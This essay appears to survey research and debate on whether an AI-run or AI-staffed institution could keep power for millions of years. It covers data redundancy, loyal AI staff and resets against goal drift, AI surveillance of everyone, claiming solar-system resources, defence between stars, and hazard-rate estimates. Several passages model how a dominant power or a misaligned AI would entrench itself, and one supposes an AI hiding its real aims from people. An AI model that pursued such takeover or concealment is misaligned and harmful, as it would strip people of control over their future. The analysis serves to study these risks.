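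Computers occasionally corrupt stored data, but they can fix the errors by comparing several copies. In the comments on the Forethought essay, Finnveden estimates what it would take to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. He assumes that each bit has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping each day. A single bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. If the computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets them daily to the majority value, a million or more bits will still end up wrong. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the whole petabyte is about 1 in 10,000.

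Finnveden would also keep five such stores in different parts of the world to guard against earthquakes and accidents, making 25 copies in all. Trammell asked whether a civilisation that spent 96% of its storage on backups could still compete with others. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need so much protection.

The second step is to find staff who share the institution's goals. Human officials grow old and have ambitions of their own. AGI systems could do all their jobs, and the institution could test each system in thousands of simulated crises before trusting it. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could probably solve this problem, because it wouldn't need AI smarter than people and could use slow, expensive methods without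 a competitor overtaking it.

Even a loyal AI might change its goals as it learned about the world, so the third step is to prevent drift. The institution could often reset its AIs to an earlier, tested state. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the AI that did it. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each differently and take a majority vote. If some line of argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could ban that kind of philosophy, or even stop technological progress.

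Finally, the institution would have to watch for challengers. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If it fell by a factor of 100, the surveillance would cost 7% of today's output. The institution might also need less surveillance than this, watching only for weapons of mass destruction, rival powers and unauthorised space travel.

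The same methods could protect free elections instead of a tyrant, so that voters could change anything except their right to vote. MacAskill points out that a dictator might not need much surveillance if he could design his subjects to approve of him.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and surveillance solid. They are less sure of those about building loyal AI and preventing drift, since they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might change.

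### How small the yearly risk would have to be

If a position has the same hazard rate h every year, its chance of lasting t years is

e^(−ht)

For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk can be no higher than

ln(2) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.00007% a year

which is about 6,600 times smaller than the 0.45% a year that ancient empires faced.

| Risk per year | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
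|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 220 years | 1% | Almost none |
| 0.0045% | 22,000 years | 96% | Almost none |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.00007% | 1.4 million years | 99.9% | 50% |

Separate risks add up, so removing most of them isn't enough to make a dominant position last indefinitely. The second row shows what would happen if AI removed 99% of the risk that ancient empires faced. Dictators usually lose power for some other reason before old age removes them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which found that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

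Ageless, loyal AI staff would prevent succession crises and most mutinies, and error correction would prevent random corruption. Natural disasters would remain a threat. One estimate puts the chance that they destroy human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give it a less than even chance of lasting a million years. An AI institution should do better, because large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by darkening the sky and killing crops, and machines can run on nuclear power.

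Other risks would remain, such as mistakes that all the AIs make together, conflict between distant parts of the institution, disloyal successors and unforeseen inventions. The institution would have to keep the combined risk below one in a million a year, and it could hardly check that it had. A thousand years without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 0.3% a year. Simulations could provide more evidence, but only about dangers that someone had thought to simulate.

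### Claiming the solar system

A dominant country might also lose its position without any failure of this kind if others caught up. Davidson explains in his Forethought essay how resources in space could prevent that. Space holds far more energy than the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. A country might outgrow the others until it produced 90% of the world's output. Once its technology reached physical limits, its growth would stop and the others would gradually catch up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials while it was ahead, the others could match its technology and still have only a ninth of its resources combined.

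Claiming resources in this way would make an existing lead permanent, but might not increase it. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system, especially if the others realised what was at stake. It could claim more if the first factories in space quickly built others, leaving little for latecomers. MacAskill's *how to make the future better* raises the same possibility for a single company, which could come to dominate others without military action.

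The leader's rivals might have decades to respond. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* cites a 2013 estimate that surrounding the sun with solar collectors built from Mercury would take about 36 years. The estimate doesn't account for refining the materials, but it also assumes each collector takes five years to make, which is probably too slow for a world with AGI. During that time, the leader's factories and government on Earth would still be within range of its rivals' missiles.

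### Defence between the stars

A claim in space lasts only as long as its owner can defend it. MacAskill argues that defence may be much easier than attack between star systems. If so, whoever settled a system first could keep it indefinitely. An invader would have to carry its forces across several light years and slow them down on arrival, while the defender could use the whole energy output of a star against them.

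Defenders have had such advantages before, with castles and trenches, for example, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the advantage could be permanent if it still held after every important technology had been invented. Settlement of other star systems could also start soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way.

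However, an advantage for defenders also protects small powers. If two countries sent out spacecraft at the same time, each could keep what it reached, and neither would ever dominate the other. A colony that rebelled would be just as hard for its founders to reconquer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore think a dominant institution might have to stop anyone else from leaving.

The defender's advantage may also be missing within the solar system, where a would-be ruler would first need it, because light travels between Earth and Mars in minutes. Destroying a planet would also be easier than occupying it, because planets move in predictable orbits and an object travelling at nearly the speed of light gives little warning.

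### Flaws that every copy shares

Majority votes work well against random mistakes. If five AIs each have an independent 1% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 times. If the mistakes come from a flaw all five share, they are all wrong together one time in 100, and adding more copies doesn't help.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the Forethought essay, gives the example of a civilisation permanently committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the other AIs accept it because they all share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing. The civilisation then devotes itself to something its founders never wanted, even though no file has been corrupted and no AI has rebelled.

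Finnveden replied that a very cautious civilisation could give most of its AIs narrow jobs, let a few work on technology and forbid anything that looked like philosophy, though this seemed to him a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that technology and philosophy could be kept apart, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought that what an institution would have to give up for stability, possibly most of what it valued, mattered more than whether stability was possible.

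The flaw in this example would change what the institution wanted but might leave it in power, whereas a flaw in its computer security could end its rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call such a security flaw their main uncertainty about challengers, because an attack on one centralised worldwide system might do damage that it couldn't do in a divided world.

### Distant parts and new inventions

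An institution spread across the galaxy couldn't settle every question centrally. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a colony on one side might wait 200,000 years for an answer from the other. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that each colony carry a perfect copy of the original goals and a fixed procedure for settling disagreements when colonies meet.

Spreading out makes the institution harder to destroy but gives it more chances to split. If one of 1,000 colonies survives a disaster, it can restore the rest. But if each colony has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of abandoning the original goals, one will do so about every thousand years. A single defection would hardly matter unless that colony then conquered or persuaded the others.

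Unknown technology could help nearby challengers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it implausible that any invention would let a powerless group overcome an actor with far more resources and as many loyal AIs as it wanted. They also expect technological surprises to end once people or AIs have invented everything possible. But that could take a long time, and an institution that stopped its own research to protect its goals would have to stop everyone else's too.

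Small risks add up when an institution has to watch billions of people. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of bringing the institution down, the total risk would be about 0.8% a year, higher than the risk ancient empires faced. But a serious attempt would probably take many steps, any of which might expose it, and the institution could learn from each failure.

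### An AI's own successors

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not discuss whether a stable institution would be possible after a takeover by misaligned AI. The makers of such an AI would have failed to give it the goals they intended, and it would face the same problem whenever it built a more capable AI.

The AI would have some advantages over people in passing its goals on to a successor. It could copy itself exactly, experiment on the copies and perhaps understand neural networks much better than people do. But its goals might be a disordered set of habits left over from training, with no clear statement of them to pass on. A smarter successor could also hide its real aims, just as the AI had hidden its own from people. Even if each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the goals, they would have only about a 50% chance of surviving 69 handovers.

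An AI could avoid this danger by never building anything cleverer than itself. It could safely stop once it was dominant, but if it stopped while it still had rivals, it would risk being overtaken by one that kept going. The danger is therefore greatest before the AI's position is secure.

If an AI did lose control to its successor, the first AI's dominance would end, but people wouldn't regain power, because the successor would rule them instead.

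### Hanson and Karnofsky on the cost of control

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog *Cold Takes*, imagined a government ruling over digital people, whose minds run on computers. The government could programme their virtual world to return to an earlier state whenever it was about to lose power, and so might rule for billions of years. Hanson objected in 2021 that control costs money, and that a society that spends too much on it may lose to others that don't.

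Hanson replied in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that digital people in a competitive world would do nearly all the work, including building and maintaining the computers. If the government replaced them with copies from generations earlier, its workers would know how to use only obsolete equipment. Spying and censorship would also be expensive, and even a small reduction in growth would add up. If control reduced a society's growth from 3% to 2.5% a year, an initially equal rival would be twice its size in about 140 years.

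Karnofsky answered in the comments that a government could reset people's minds while keeping the results of their research. Hanson had conceded that a society would lose little by preventing changes to something that barely affected people's work, such as the colour of their virtual wallpaper. A government that wanted only to keep the same rulers and a few official doctrines might also lose very little, so Hanson's objection is strongest against detailed control of everyday life.

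Hanson made two exceptions, and both worry him. A world government would have no competitors, and a government that was very easy to defend could ignore them. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky agreed that competition between societies was the source of change that technology seemed least likely to remove. He described three ways this competition might still end. The first project to automate science might turn a lead of a few months into one equivalent to several centuries of progress, the great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack.

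Hanson and Karnofsky therefore disagree mainly about whether there will be an unchallenged ruler, and less about what one could do. Karnofsky's first route to such a ruler is a fast jump in AI ability, which Hanson has long considered very unlikely. Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his own case.

If competition continued, the result might still be predictable. Karnofsky thinks the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings could fill most of the galaxy, regardless of what anyone wanted. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would be subject to natural selection. People who couldn't keep up would have little say in such a world, even though no single actor would dominate it.

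In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson adds that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change. Software doesn't age, yet it gradually stops working properly. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while humanity decides what it wants, but Hanson warns that any authority with that much power could itself impose a permanent set of values.

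### Decades and millions of years

Doubts about whether an AI could rule for millions of years give little reason to worry less about catastrophe, because a dominant actor could do permanent harm within decades. Even at the ancient empires' collapse risk of 0.45% a year, a dominant position would have an 87% chance of lasting 30 years. In that time, an AI could kill everyone, replace a whole generation of engineers, or send out the first spacecraft to other stars.

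The length of an AI's rule would matter much more if people survived and could still govern themselves afterwards. MacAskill suggests that a short period of control could grow into a very long one. A world government that was secure for ten years could use them to make itself secure for the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government wouldn't need the technology for permanent rule when it took power, as long as it could develop that technology before its position weakened.

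In terms of hazard rates, the risk would have to keep falling. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade. All the risk the government would ever face then adds up to

10 × 1% × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 20%

and its chance of lasting for ever is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. With a constant risk of 1% a year, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000.

Ancient empires did not become less likely to collapse as they aged, but their rulers couldn't redesign their officials or test them in simulated crises. An AI government might reduce its risk of collapse for a while and then be unable to reduce it further, perhaps because of an undetected flaw. If the remaining risk were 0.01% a year, the government would last another 10,000 years on average, about twice as long as states have existed.
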